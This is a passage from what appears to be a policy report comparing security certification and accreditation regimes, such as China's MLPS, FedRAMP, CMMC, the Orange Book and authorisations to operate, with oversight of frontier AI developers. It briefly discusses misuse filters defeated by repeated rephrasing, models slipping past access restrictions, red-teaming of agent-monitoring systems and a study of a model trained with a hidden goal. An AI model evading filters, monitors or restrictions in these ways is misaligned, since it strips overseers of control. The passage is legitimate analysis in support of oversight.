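Proving that a company has reached a level is much harder. An assessor can confirm that the recommended measures are in place but can't stage a billion-dollar attack to test them. AI may also make the levels out of date, because they are defined partly by the number of people and amount of money behind an attack. A small group with a model as good at hacking as Astra may be able to do work that took a much larger team in 2024, so it might get past measures that would have stopped it then.

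Judging by their public statements from 2025, developers were around the middle of RAND's scale at best. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it described the main threat as sophisticated non-state attackers, such as criminal groups. The standard didn't cover the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. This is close to RAND's level 3 but falls short on insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended protection roughly equal to level 2 for models that reach its thresholds for cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These were only recommendations, which a developer can publish long before meeting them.

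Documents from 2026 are harder to place on the scale. Anthropic stopped assigning ASL standards to its models in February. We can't infer from OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra which thieves the company could keep out. Developers also draw on different standards. Mitch and colleagues point out that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft cite at least six standards, including NIST's catalogue, RAND's levels and an accountants' standard for service companies. A shared tier would mean little unless developers also agreed on the protection it required.

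### Why controls for stored weights carry over

A model's weights are files, and security engineers have decades of experience protecting files. Developers can limit who has access, require two people to approve a copy and log every attempt. NIST's catalogue contains most of the controls they need, including many that its baselines leave out.

The large size of model weight files makes them easier to protect. If a model has 1 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1 terabyte. A thief who can send out 1 gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to copy them. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the theft takes more than 11 days, and staff have much longer to notice it. Anthropic included limits of this kind in its ASL-3 protections.

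Weights in use are harder to protect. To answer customers, a developer must load them onto many chips, often in several data centres, and encrypting the stored files doesn't protect the copies in the chips' memory. RAND recommends *confidential computing*, which uses special hardware to protect data while a program is using it. This is still an ordinary security problem, though the solutions are less mature.

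### Safeguards against misuse and harmful behaviour

Controls designed for intruders, such as logging, do less to prevent misuse by paying customers. A security team knows that 500 failed logins in a minute are suspicious. But a question about how a virus spreads between people could come from a nursing student or someone planning an attack, so a developer can log every question and still not know which ones are cause for concern.

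Access control has a similar problem. A password is either right or wrong, but a filter that blocks dangerous requests has to estimate what the user wants and will sometimes be mistaken. If a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests and someone rephrases the same request 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can suspend an account after several blocked requests. Still, the developer needs a combination of safeguards, and a regulator can't judge the filter by its success rate alone.

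Harmful behaviour by the model itself is harder still to address. Part of the security catalogue applies, because a developer can treat an AI agent like a new employee, giving it only the access it needs and logging what it does. This limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't prevent it from misusing the access it has. A model that is good at finding software flaws may also get around the restrictions.

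In October 2023, Ee and colleagues noted that AI had no equivalent of NIST's catalogue and urged NIST or an industry body to write one. They also recommended separate databases of techniques for attacking AI models and techniques for using models to attack others, along with possible countermeasures. They warned that criminals could learn from such databases and suggested limiting public access. A complete catalogue of safeguards against misuse might therefore have to be partly secret, making it harder for outsiders to check than NIST's.

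Companies' safety frameworks still had large gaps two years later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The median was 21% on the criteria for treating risks, which include safeguards. The scores reflect written commitments, so a company that hasn't described its good safeguards would also score badly.

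The frameworks' wording is more informative than their scores. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. For the risk of losing control of a model, most described open research questions. An outsider can't tell from such a promise whether a company will be ready when its model reaches the next tier.

Existing practice is enough to begin a catalogue. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A regulator could collect these commitments and require every developer in a tier to adopt the relevant ones or justify an alternative, as the payment card industry does. This would do little about loss of control, because even the best companies have few safeguards against it for others to copy.

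OpenAI's 2025 framework defined a tier before its safeguards. It described Critical capability but not the protections such a model would need, and it required the company to halt further development at that point until it had specified them. About 16 months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The MLPS chapter for level 5 is similarly empty, but the people responsible for those systems have requirements from elsewhere, whereas nobody may have written the equivalent requirements for AI yet.

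OpenAI's original rule is a sensible default for a regulator when the law creates a tier without listing adequate safeguards. The developer should have to propose safeguards and get them accepted before it continues. It knows the model best, and the prospect of delay would give it a strong reason to work on safeguards early. Without such a default, putting a model in a higher tier might not change what its developer has to do.

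## Who checks compliance and what a pass proves

Once an operator has its list of safeguards, someone has to check whether they exist and work. China leaves most of this checking to licensed commercial firms, while the US Defense Department for years accepted its contractors' own statements that they complied. Anthropic has recently let outside evaluators work in its offices.

### How an MLPS assessment works

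GB/T 28448-2019, the national standard for MLPS assessments, lists what to look at, which steps to take and what counts as a pass for each clause of the control baseline. Assessors interview staff and examine documents, equipment and settings. They also test devices by making them perform an action and comparing the result with the expected one.

Suppose an assessor visits the large Guangdong hospital whose outpatient registration system is at level 3. The assessor first surveys the system, traces how patients' data moves through it, and picks the equipment, documents and people to check. For the clauses on logins, the assessor might ask the security manager how staff get accounts, look through the list of users for shared accounts and empty passwords, and then try to reach the patient database without logging in. The system meets a clause if every check gives the result it requires. Otherwise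 the result is "partly meets" or "does not meet".

Higher levels get more thorough checks. At levels 1 and 2, the assessor checks only some kinds of equipment, and only some items of each kind. At level 3 the sample has to include nearly every kind, and at level 4 every kind. Interviews range from a few general questions at level 1 to many difficult ones at level 4. But even at level 4 the assessor checks only some items of each kind, so if the hospital has 200 identical computers, the assessor will probably never look at most of them.

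The assessor then considers the system as a whole. A gap in one safeguard may matter less if another covers it. For example, a locked and guarded room helps to protect a machine that nobody has bolted down. In such cases the assessor can change the result for the clause. For the problems that remain, the assessor estimates how likely an attacker is to exploit each one and how much damage would follow. Likelihood therefore counts in the assessment, even though it plays no part in setting the level. The report ends with one of three conclusions:

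| Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | No problems, and a score of 100 |
| Basically meets them | Some problems, none of them high-risk, and a score at or above a minimum |
| Does not meet them | At least one high-risk problem, or too large a share of medium- and low-risk ones |

The standard gives no figure for the minimum score. A single high-risk problem fails a system however well it does on everything else, so the result depends heavily on which problems assessors call high-risk.

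In 2019 the Zhongguancun Information Security Evaluation Alliance, an industry association, circulated a draft guide on when assessors may rate a system high-risk. They may do so if the system has no backups or accepts a default password that nobody has changed, and no other safeguard makes up for either problem. A weak password that works also counts, as does a serious, publicly known flaw left unfixed on an internet-connected device. Some problems count only at level 3 and above, such as letting staff manage core equipment over an uncontrolled network with only a password.

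In many of its cases, the draft lets the assessor lower the rating if something else reduces the risk. For example, a weak password matters less if the account also needs a second form of identification or the device is too unimportant to affect the rest of the system. This is sensible, because a weak password on a lobby screen shouldn't make a whole hospital fail. But it also means the assessor's judgement can decide whether a client passes.

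### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The client usually chooses and pays the assessor. Northern Laboratory (2026), an assessor in Shenyang that has applied to list its shares in Beijing, told the stock exchange that most of its revenue comes from government bodies, public institutions and state-owned companies, which mainly choose suppliers by tender.

Price counts in these tenders, but the lowest bid doesn't always win. In 2024, Northern Laboratory won a contract to assess Shenyang's government systems with a bid of 3.48 million yuan, although three of its five rivals had bid less. In a 2022 tender for systems on a government cloud platform, it bid 1.995 million yuan and won, although the lowest bid was 1.204 million. The company attributes such wins to its technical scores, which reflect its qualifications and experience.

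Even so, its average price for an MLPS report has fallen steeply:

| Level of the system | 2022 | First half of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 54,900 yuan | 41,000 yuan | −25% |
| Level 3 | 62,600 yuan | 44,900 yuan | −28% |

A level 3 assessment now brings in only about 10% more than a level 2 assessment, although it must cover more requirements in greater depth. Northern Laboratory attributes the fall in prices to differences between projects, larger batches of systems and better tools. Its gross margin on security services barely changed, from 67% in 2022 to 69% in the first half of 2025, so its costs must have fallen about as fast as its prices. The accounts don't show whether the company has become more efficient or is doing less work on each system.

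The stock exchange was more concerned about outsourcing. Northern Laboratory bought outside help on 59 of its 548 MLPS projects in 2022 and 45 of 737 in 2024, mostly from firms not licensed to do MLPS assessments. The rules for assessors forbid subcontracting. The authorities can order a firm that breaks them to correct the violation and, in serious cases, suspend its assessment work while it does so and publicise the case. Northern Laboratory replied, and its sponsor and lawyers agreed, that suppliers did only peripheral work, such as preparing forms, listing equipment and mapping networks, and that it had faced no penalty.

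The peripheral work could be large. In a 2023 project for the police bureau of a development zone near Shenyang, an unlicensed supplier accounted for 66% of the cost. Northern Laboratory said this was because someone had to gather information from each of the 19 local offices involved.

Listing a client's equipment is also more important than the word "peripheral" suggests, because under GB/T 28448-2019 the assessor uses the list to decide what to assess. If the supplier leaves a server off the list, nobody will test it, yet the final report can still be accurate about everything it covers. Northern Laboratory's staff review the suppliers' work, but a missing server is much harder to notice than a mistake about a listed one.

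Selling other services to the same clients creates another conflict of interest. In the first half of 2025, Northern Laboratory also earned money from the same police bureau for maintaining its computer systems and running its network security. The two contracts may have covered different systems, but an assessor that hopes to win a client's maintenance work has a reason not to fail that client.

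The best evidence that these arrangements affect results comes from outside cybersecurity. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading was within the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone, but a regulator could copy all of the changes together.

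### Assessors of American cloud services

Cloud providers that apply to FedRAMP also choose and pay their assessors. To guard against leniency, an accreditation body checks that assessors are competent and independent, and an assessor may not advise a provider and then assess the same service. Government staff, whom the provider doesn't pay, also read the assessor's report before an agency relies on it.

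The second reading works only if the government can realistically refuse approval. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, in December 2024. FedRAMP's reviewers had complained that missing documentation left them without confidence in the service's security, but agencies were already using it so widely that a refusal would have disrupted the government's own work.

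An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. If an assessor finds a serious problem in a model that hospitals, ministries and banks already depend on, the regulator will be under pressure to tolerate the problem. An assessor's findings have far more influence before the model is released.

### What outside checks found after self-attestation

From the end of 2017, American defence contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements. They agreed to this in their contracts, and the Defense Department did not routinely check whether they complied. In 2019, the department's inspector general published an audit that found weaknesses at all nine contractors it had assessed, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and known flaws that nobody had fixed. Nine companies are too few to give a failure rate for the whole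 industry, but the audit also found that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance, so they would not have noticed a high rate.

The department then began to require a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, down to a minimum of −203. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142 and that it had met only 22% of the requirements. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that mislead it.

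The government learned of the case from a whistleblower, who received part of the settlement. An official who looked up MORSECORP's score would have found it nearly perfect. A false score can therefore be worse than no score if it leads officials to check other contractors instead.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Most contractors that hold the kind of information MORSECORP held will need a certificate from an accredited assessor every three years, and government staff will assess a small group with the most sensitive work. CMMC adds an outside check, but the conflict of interest remains because the contractor still chooses and pays the accredited assessor.

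In American health care, most organisations under HIPAA are never audited. In 2016 and 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services audited 166 health care organisations and 41 of their contractors. Only 14% of the organisations and 17% of the contractors had largely done the required risk analysis. This is a more basic failure than a weak password, because an organisation that has not analysed its risks can't know which safeguards it needs.

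The audits were also narrow. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that they had covered only 8 of the rules' 180 requirements, and none of the physical or technical safeguards. An organisation could have passed without anyone checking whether its records were encrypted.

Many of the organisations in these cases probably believed they were doing enough, and the cases don't show that most self-assessments are dishonest. But a security manager will leave a flaw out of a self-assessment whether they don't know about it or want to hide it, and only an outsider is likely to correct the omission.

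### Whether a pass means a system is secure

A breach at a company that passed an assessment doesn't prove the assessor made a mistake, since the company may have changed something afterwards. The American retailer Target was certified under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. About two months later, intruders began copying the details of some 40 million cards. Nobody had an independent record of the network's flaws on the day of the assessment, so Target and its critics could argue about what the assessor should have seen.

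In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) avoided this problem by building a website whose flaws they already knew. Online shops that take card payments generally need an approved company to scan them regularly for weaknesses from the outside. The researchers created an imitation shop, BuggyCart, with 35 flaws that they could switch on or off. They then bought scans, fixed only what each scanner required for a certificate, and counted the remaining flaws.

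None of the six scanners the researchers tested fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and the researchers obtained certificates for an imitation shop that still had major flaws. They also wrote a simple scanner and ran it on 1,203 real online shops. At 86% of them, it found at least one violation for which the shop should have lost its certificate. The imitation shop is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which flaws the scanners should have found. The survey suggests that the problem also exists outside the laboratory, though a violation isn't always something an intruder could use.

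Scanning companies compete for customers, and a shop that wants a certificate quickly has little reason to choose the strictest one. Rahaman and colleagues didn't test whether this incentive caused the failures, but their method gives a regulator a cheap way to find out how good its assessors are.

We can learn more from a failed check than from a pass. In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, reported that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were operating without a valid authorisation. The inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting them down, but OPM kept them running. None of the 47 systems required staff to log in with their government smart cards, and OPM had no complete list of its servers and databases.

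Intruders had already copied files from background investigations that summer. The files covered 21.5 million people, including applicants for security clearances and their families. In December the intruders copied 4.2 million personnel records, and OPM did not discover the intrusion until April 2015.

A signed authorisation would not have stopped an intruder with a stolen password. But the inspector general reported that the agency didn't know what equipment it had and didn't properly check who was using it, and both failures make an intruder's work easier. The assessors found real problems, but the agency did too little to fix them in time. Checking therefore protects a system only if someone acts on a bad result. That depends partly on the official who accepts the risk and partly on penalties.

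Inspectors general rate each agency's security programme on a five-step scale, from improvised to fully optimised, and generally consider it effective at the fourth step or above. For fiscal year 2020, they found effective programmes at only 7 of the 23 large civilian agencies that the Government Accountability Office studied. The office recommended a more precise overall rating, because labelling programmes only "effective" or "not effective" hides progress. The five-step scale mostly measures how well an agency manages security, so a good rating doesn't show that an intruder would fail.

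A lack of public data, which also limited the RAND team's comparison, makes it hard to tell whether organisations that pass have fewer breaches than those that fail. A regulator could start to fill this gap by publishing, for each level, how many systems passed and how many of those later suffered a serious breach.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR access much like that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore examine the information and publish their conclusions.

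*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto its reports. METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they evaluate is less of a problem for frontier AI than under MLPS. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in those companies or depend on them financially. METR has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. A company that dislikes a report can therefore threaten to withdraw that access, but METR has no fees to lose, whereas a firm like Northern Laboratory could lose a paying client.

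Access has already produced results that outsiders could not have obtained. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the same report and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

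Anthropic's public statement was literally true, and its private report described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, so the difference was hardly a scandal. But only someone who read both versions could have noticed it, and a company that knows someone will compare them has good reason to word its public claims carefully.

The public, however, has to take much of METR's work on trust. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it judged that the redactions were justified on balance. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions in METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic were therefore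 a change.

The November report's subject partly explains the redactions, because competitors would be very interested in how a rival speeds up its research. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evaluators with deeper access may tend to be able to publish a smaller share of what they know, because more of it is secret.

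Anthropic's explanation justifies withholding evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. China's police and American agencies receive detailed assessment files that the public never sees. An AI regulator could likewise receive METR's full report, while everyone else reads the redacted version. At least one body with no stake in the company's success could then check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

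Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

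The point about authority is right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. The point about independence is harder to assess. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's wording and disclosed how much evidence the company had removed, which a captured evaluator would probably have avoided. But friendship is more likely to affect which questions evaluators think to ask than what they write about the answers, and readers can't tell from a published report which questions were never asked.

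Even bank supervisors can miss a great deal. In 2012, about 65 federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later concluded that the bank had withheld important information from them. On-site examiners still depend on others to tell them where to look, unless they have the right to search for themselves. Six people with employee-like access may therefore be more effective than a larger team that has to request each document.

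Good evaluators need more than access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed expertise and tests that others can repeat. The BuggyCart method could also measure evaluators' skill in AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

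Only four teams took part, so differences in skill could partly explain the result, but it is consistent with the argument for deep access. A regulator could run such exercises regularly, giving evaluators a model with a hidden ability or a monitoring system with a known hole, and license only those who find enough of the planted problems.

### Few developers and few evaluators

There are very few frontier AI developers, which gives AI oversight a large advantage over every security scheme discussed so far. The health department's 207 HIPAA audits covered about one in 5,000 of the organisations subject to the law. The Defense Department expects about 76,600 companies to need a CMMC certificate from an outside assessor every three years, or about 25,500 a year. If 1,000 assessors worked 250 days a year on nothing else, each company would get about ten days of one person's time every three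 years.

If a regulator placed six evaluators at each of the 12 AI companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, it would need 72 people. Each company would get 1,500 days of evaluators' time a year, or 4,500 over three years, which is 450 times as much as a defence contractor gets.

With that much time, evaluators could rely less on samples and checklists. They could watch a dangerous-capability test run, repeat it with better instructions, read the logs of AI agents and interview the engineers who disagreed with a release. They could also return the next week to check for changes. An MLPS assessor who has quoted 44,900 yuan for the whole job can do very little of this.

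Finding the 72 people would be hard, however. Evaluators have to understand how a model may behave differently during a test and how a weak test can miss an ability, and they often need to know a lot of biology or computer security. AI companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more. METR ran the joint exercise with four companies and also has staff inside Anthropic. If METR overlooks a problem, the outside checks at several of the most important companies may miss it too. Paying for several independent groups would cost more, but they could check one another's methods.

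Evaluators also need specific requirements to check. Stelling and colleagues gave most company frameworks low scores, so confirming that a company had kept every promise in its framework could prove very little. MLPS assessors have the opposite problem, with hundreds of precise clauses to check and too little time to investigate further. AI evaluators could have plenty of time for each company, so a regulator could set a short list of firm requirements and let evaluators investigate whatever worries them. The regulator should choose the evaluators itself and pay them from a fund that all the developers contribute to, so that no company can replace an evaluator who gives it a bad result.

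## Permission to operate for classified systems and for AI models

An evaluator can report weaknesses in a system's safeguards, but someone else has to decide whether the system runs anyway. In accreditation, a named official reads the assessor's report, makes that decision, and may issue an *authorisation to operate* (ATO).

### Accepting the risk that remains

Suppose the veterans' hospital wants to start using its appointment system for cancer referrals. The assessor finds that one server runs an old database that no longer gets security updates, and the hospital needs eight months to replace it. The official has to weigh the *residual risk*, the risk left once the safeguards are in place, against the harm to patients of going without the system until the server is replaced. The official might approve the system for a year, on condition that staff disconnect the server from the internet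 now and replace it on schedule. If they miss the date, the official can withdraw the approval.

The assessor can estimate how easily an intruder could exploit the old database, but has no authority to decide that faster referrals are worth the risk. Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced*, a study of the approval process written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that agencies may hire contractors to assess a system but only a government official may accept the risk.

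Officials can usually do more than approve or deny a system. A process the Defense Department adopted in 2007 gave them four options: approval for up to three years, interim approval for up to 180 days while the system's managers fixed serious problems, permission to run the system only for specified tests, and denial.

An approval covers a system in a particular setting. An agency that wants to use approved software for a different mission, with different staff and procedures, generally needs a separate approval. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Misunderstood ATOs Are Costing Agencies Time, Money*, David Raley, a Marine Corps technology official, blames many delays on people who think the approval applies to the software itself. The mistake is understandable because the government once tried to grade software on its own.

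### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s, the US armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, wanted staff without clearances to use a mainframe that occasionally held details of classified missions. Experts told the Pentagon in 1970 that no existing technology could do this safely. Two years later, another panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing $100 million a year. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how the government first paid for special secure systems and then, in the late 1970s, decided to grade commercial products instead.

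The grading criteria came out in 1983, and the Defense Department reissued them as a standard in 1985, according to Chokhani (1992). They became known as the Orange Book. A centre at the National Security Agency graded products from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. Each class added requirements to the one below:

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict who reads their files | 1 |
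| C2 | The system logs what each person does and clears leftover data before reusing storage | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels data by classification and stops programs from passing it to people without clearance | 28 |
| B2 | Developers structure the design clearly and search for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
| B3 | The security core is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
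| A1 | Developers verify the design mathematically | 4 |

The centre expected companies to start at C2 and move up to higher classes. Instead, 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or below, and some of the 76 were repeats for new versions of the same product. Few customers wanted the higher classes. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 because it couldn't find enough buyers. By then the government had lowered its aim and was requiring agencies with national security information to use C2 systems by 1992.

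Evaluators and companies also disagreed about what the criteria meant. IBM expected a C2 rating for its RACF security software but got C1 in 1984, apparently because the software didn't clear leftover data. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow computers down too much, though a competing product cleared it and got C2. Where the rules were less clear, evaluators began to demand detailed design documents even for the lower classes, and companies hired people to write documents that their own developers didn't use.

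Evaluation took time, and companies kept releasing new versions. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, but it didn't get its C2 rating until December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. The criteria were also becoming outdated. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were meant for standalone computers. When an earlier version of Windows NT got a C2 rating in 1995, the rating didn't apply to computers connected to a network, which was how most offices wanted to use them.

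A regulator that graded AI models this way would have the same trouble. Developers would replace a model several times before a three-year evaluation finished, and a grade for a model tested alone would be of little use in judging the same model with internet access and a company's passwords.

### Common Criteria

European countries had their own grading schemes, so companies that sold abroad often had to go through two evaluations. In the late 1990s, the United States and several other countries agreed on a shared replacement, the Common Criteria. Unlike the Orange Book, it treats a product's security features separately from how thoroughly evaluators have checked them. Seven *evaluation assurance levels* describe that thoroughness, from basic testing at level 1 to mathematical verification of the design at level 7.

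A high assurance level therefore doesn't mean that a product can withstand a determined attacker. Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002, but the requirements assumed well-managed computers and users who weren't hostile. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through computers with Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The evaluators may have done their job well, but they checked the product against a much milder threat. Evaluators of an AI model could make a similar mistake if they carefully test whether it helps novices when the main danger comes from experts.

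Lipner reports that by the late 1990s, independent researchers had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014, the American body that runs the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. It switched to narrow tests of particular features. These tests are quicker and easier to repeat, but they leave more to the judgment of the official who approves the whole system.

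### Four ways to approve a whole system

A well-designed product can still be unsafe in a badly run office, so the Defense Department also had to approve whole systems. Its branches did this in different ways until 1997, when the department introduced a common process called DITSCAP. Each system's manager, assessor, approving official and user representative negotiated an agreement on the security the system needed. Negotiation suited unusual systems, but the agreements were long and hard to compare.

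DIACAP, the 2007 process with the four possible decisions, replaced these negotiations with standard lists of safeguards and a short scorecard. In March 2014, the department moved to the Risk Management Framework, which civilian agencies already used. In principle, a shared framework and catalogue of safeguards would let agencies reuse one another's work.

Eleven years later, the department announced another replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The Department of War (2025), as the department now also calls itself, said the old framework relied too heavily on static checklists and manual work. The new process has five phases, from design to operation. It is meant to automate more checks, focus on the most important safeguards and keep approvals continuously up to date. Reusing assessments is again a goal. Carroll thinks it is too early to judge the new process, but expects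 it to work best for cloud software that fits the department's existing platforms. It seems to offer less to companies seeking their first approval.

### Why approvals take so long

Carroll searched public and internal government sources for how long an approval usually takes and found no benchmarks. The best numbers come from a security firm's survey of 20 of its own projects, some of which took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects were delayed while people waited for login details or access to an agency's document system.

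Much of the delay for newcomers seems to come before an assessor arrives. A company first has to find an official with authority over its kind of system, and there is no public list. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of these officials, for areas such as aircraft, finance and space. The company must then find out what the official requires, which may be written on a website it can't open. Once the file is ready, it waits in a queue for someone who may be responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff.

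Officials also have little reason to hurry. They may be blamed if they approve a system and intruders break in, but nobody holds them responsible for the harm a delay causes, so it is safer for them to ask for one more document. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for approval. We can't check that account, but it describes a kind of harm that officials have little reason to consider under this process.

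The same process can be too lenient. Some applicants look for the official who asks for the fewest documents. Busy officials who don't know the technology may judge a file by whether it looks complete. Carroll found that assessments range from physical audits to approval over the telephone, so a long wait doesn't mean anyone has examined the system closely.

The Army has tried several shortcuts to approval. In 2025, it excused the Army National Guard from the normal process for parts of its secret network, because individual approvals would have cost another $1.5 million and a replacement network would have arrived before staff could finish them (U.S. Army, 2025). Those parts now rely on an approval that covers a much larger network. The U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025) lets corps commanders appoint approving officials for systems in the field.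 This brings the decision closer to the people who need the systems, but it also lets a commander who wants a quick decision choose the official who makes it.

The Army also plans to use AI to scan companies' code before they have a contract, starting on 23 October 2026, according to *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026). Officials hope this will cut the time for assessment and accreditation from months to minutes. Automated scans could find many technical flaws faster than a person could, but someone still has to judge whether a mission needs the software enough to justify accepting the flaws that remain.

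Congress has addressed the incentives more directly in its defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires department-wide deadlines, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal against them. The department must also report to Congress twice a year on approvals and denials. The refusal rate in those reports could be useful evidence of whether approval has become a formality.

### When one agency won't accept another's approval

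*Reciprocity* means that one organisation relies on another's security assessment instead of repeating it. FedRAMP does this for cloud services, and agencies are supposed to presume that its assessments are adequate. Reciprocity has been much less successful within the armed forces. *ATO Reciprocity*, a 2019 Department of Defense plan, recommended a way to share approvals across programmes and services, and Congress was still telling the department to expand sharing in the defence act for 2025.

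To illustrate the problem, Carroll imagines a swarm of AI-controlled drones. The Air Force approves it, and an Army unit wants to use it in much the same way. The Army's official gets access to the Air Force file but finds an unfamiliar format, different priorities among the safeguards and a different method of assessment. The official refuses to approve the swarm, so the swarm's manager puts together a new file. The intelligence agencies, whose data the drones use, need yet another file.

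Much of this is waste, and a common format would remove some of it. But the Army official may have a good reason to refuse. If the Army flies the drones closer to an enemy who can jam or capture them, the same weakness is more dangerous. Agencies should therefore share evidence more readily than decisions. If the Air Force finds a flaw in a radio link, that finding also holds for the Army, but the Air Force's decision to accept the flaw depends on its own mission.

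AI regulators could divide the work in the same way. Tests of whether Astra can break into a particular browser should give similar results in Brussels and California, so one regulator could rely on another's results. Each regulator would still have to decide what risk to accept, because one country's hospitals may run older software than another's.

### Contractors with classified systems

Under the National Industrial Security Program, a private company runs the system, but the government decides whether the system may hold classified information. The company first needs a clearance for its site, and the government reviews the company's ownership, foreign ties and senior managers. Employees who will see the classified information also need personal clearances.

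The company's security manager then writes a security plan for each system, using the separate ratings in CNSSI 1253 to choose safeguards, and tests those safeguards. Staff from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency review the plan and usually inspect the system. An agency official decides whether to approve the system for up to three years. If a contract calls for something the normal safeguards don't allow, the agency that wants the work may have to acknowledge the extra risk in writing.

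In China, too, the state makes this decision. Its state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires any system under the secrecy authorities' separate graded scheme to pass an inspection before anyone uses it.

The contractor programme is a good precedent for protecting model weights. The strictest regime outlined by Mitch and colleagues follows the same pattern, and would also let the government suspend a developer's operations. The developer would know its own systems best, and the government would decide whether the protection was good enough. But approving a plan to prevent theft does not establish that the model is safe to use.

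### Which AI act needs permission

A computer system usually has one obvious moment for approval, just before it goes into service. An AI model has at least three:

| Act | Main dangers | What a decision-maker can know |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model breaks out of a test environment, or thieves steal its weights | How good the containment and security are, and what earlier models could do |
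| Internal use | The model misuses its access to the company's systems, or speeds up AI research faster than safety work can follow | Early test results and records from training |
| Release | Customers misuse the model, or one fault affects many products | Full test results and experience from internal use |

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's law requires permission for any of these acts. California's largest frontier developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't need the state's approval for that use. China requires providers of many generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, but its rules for those services exempt organisations that don't offer them to the public.

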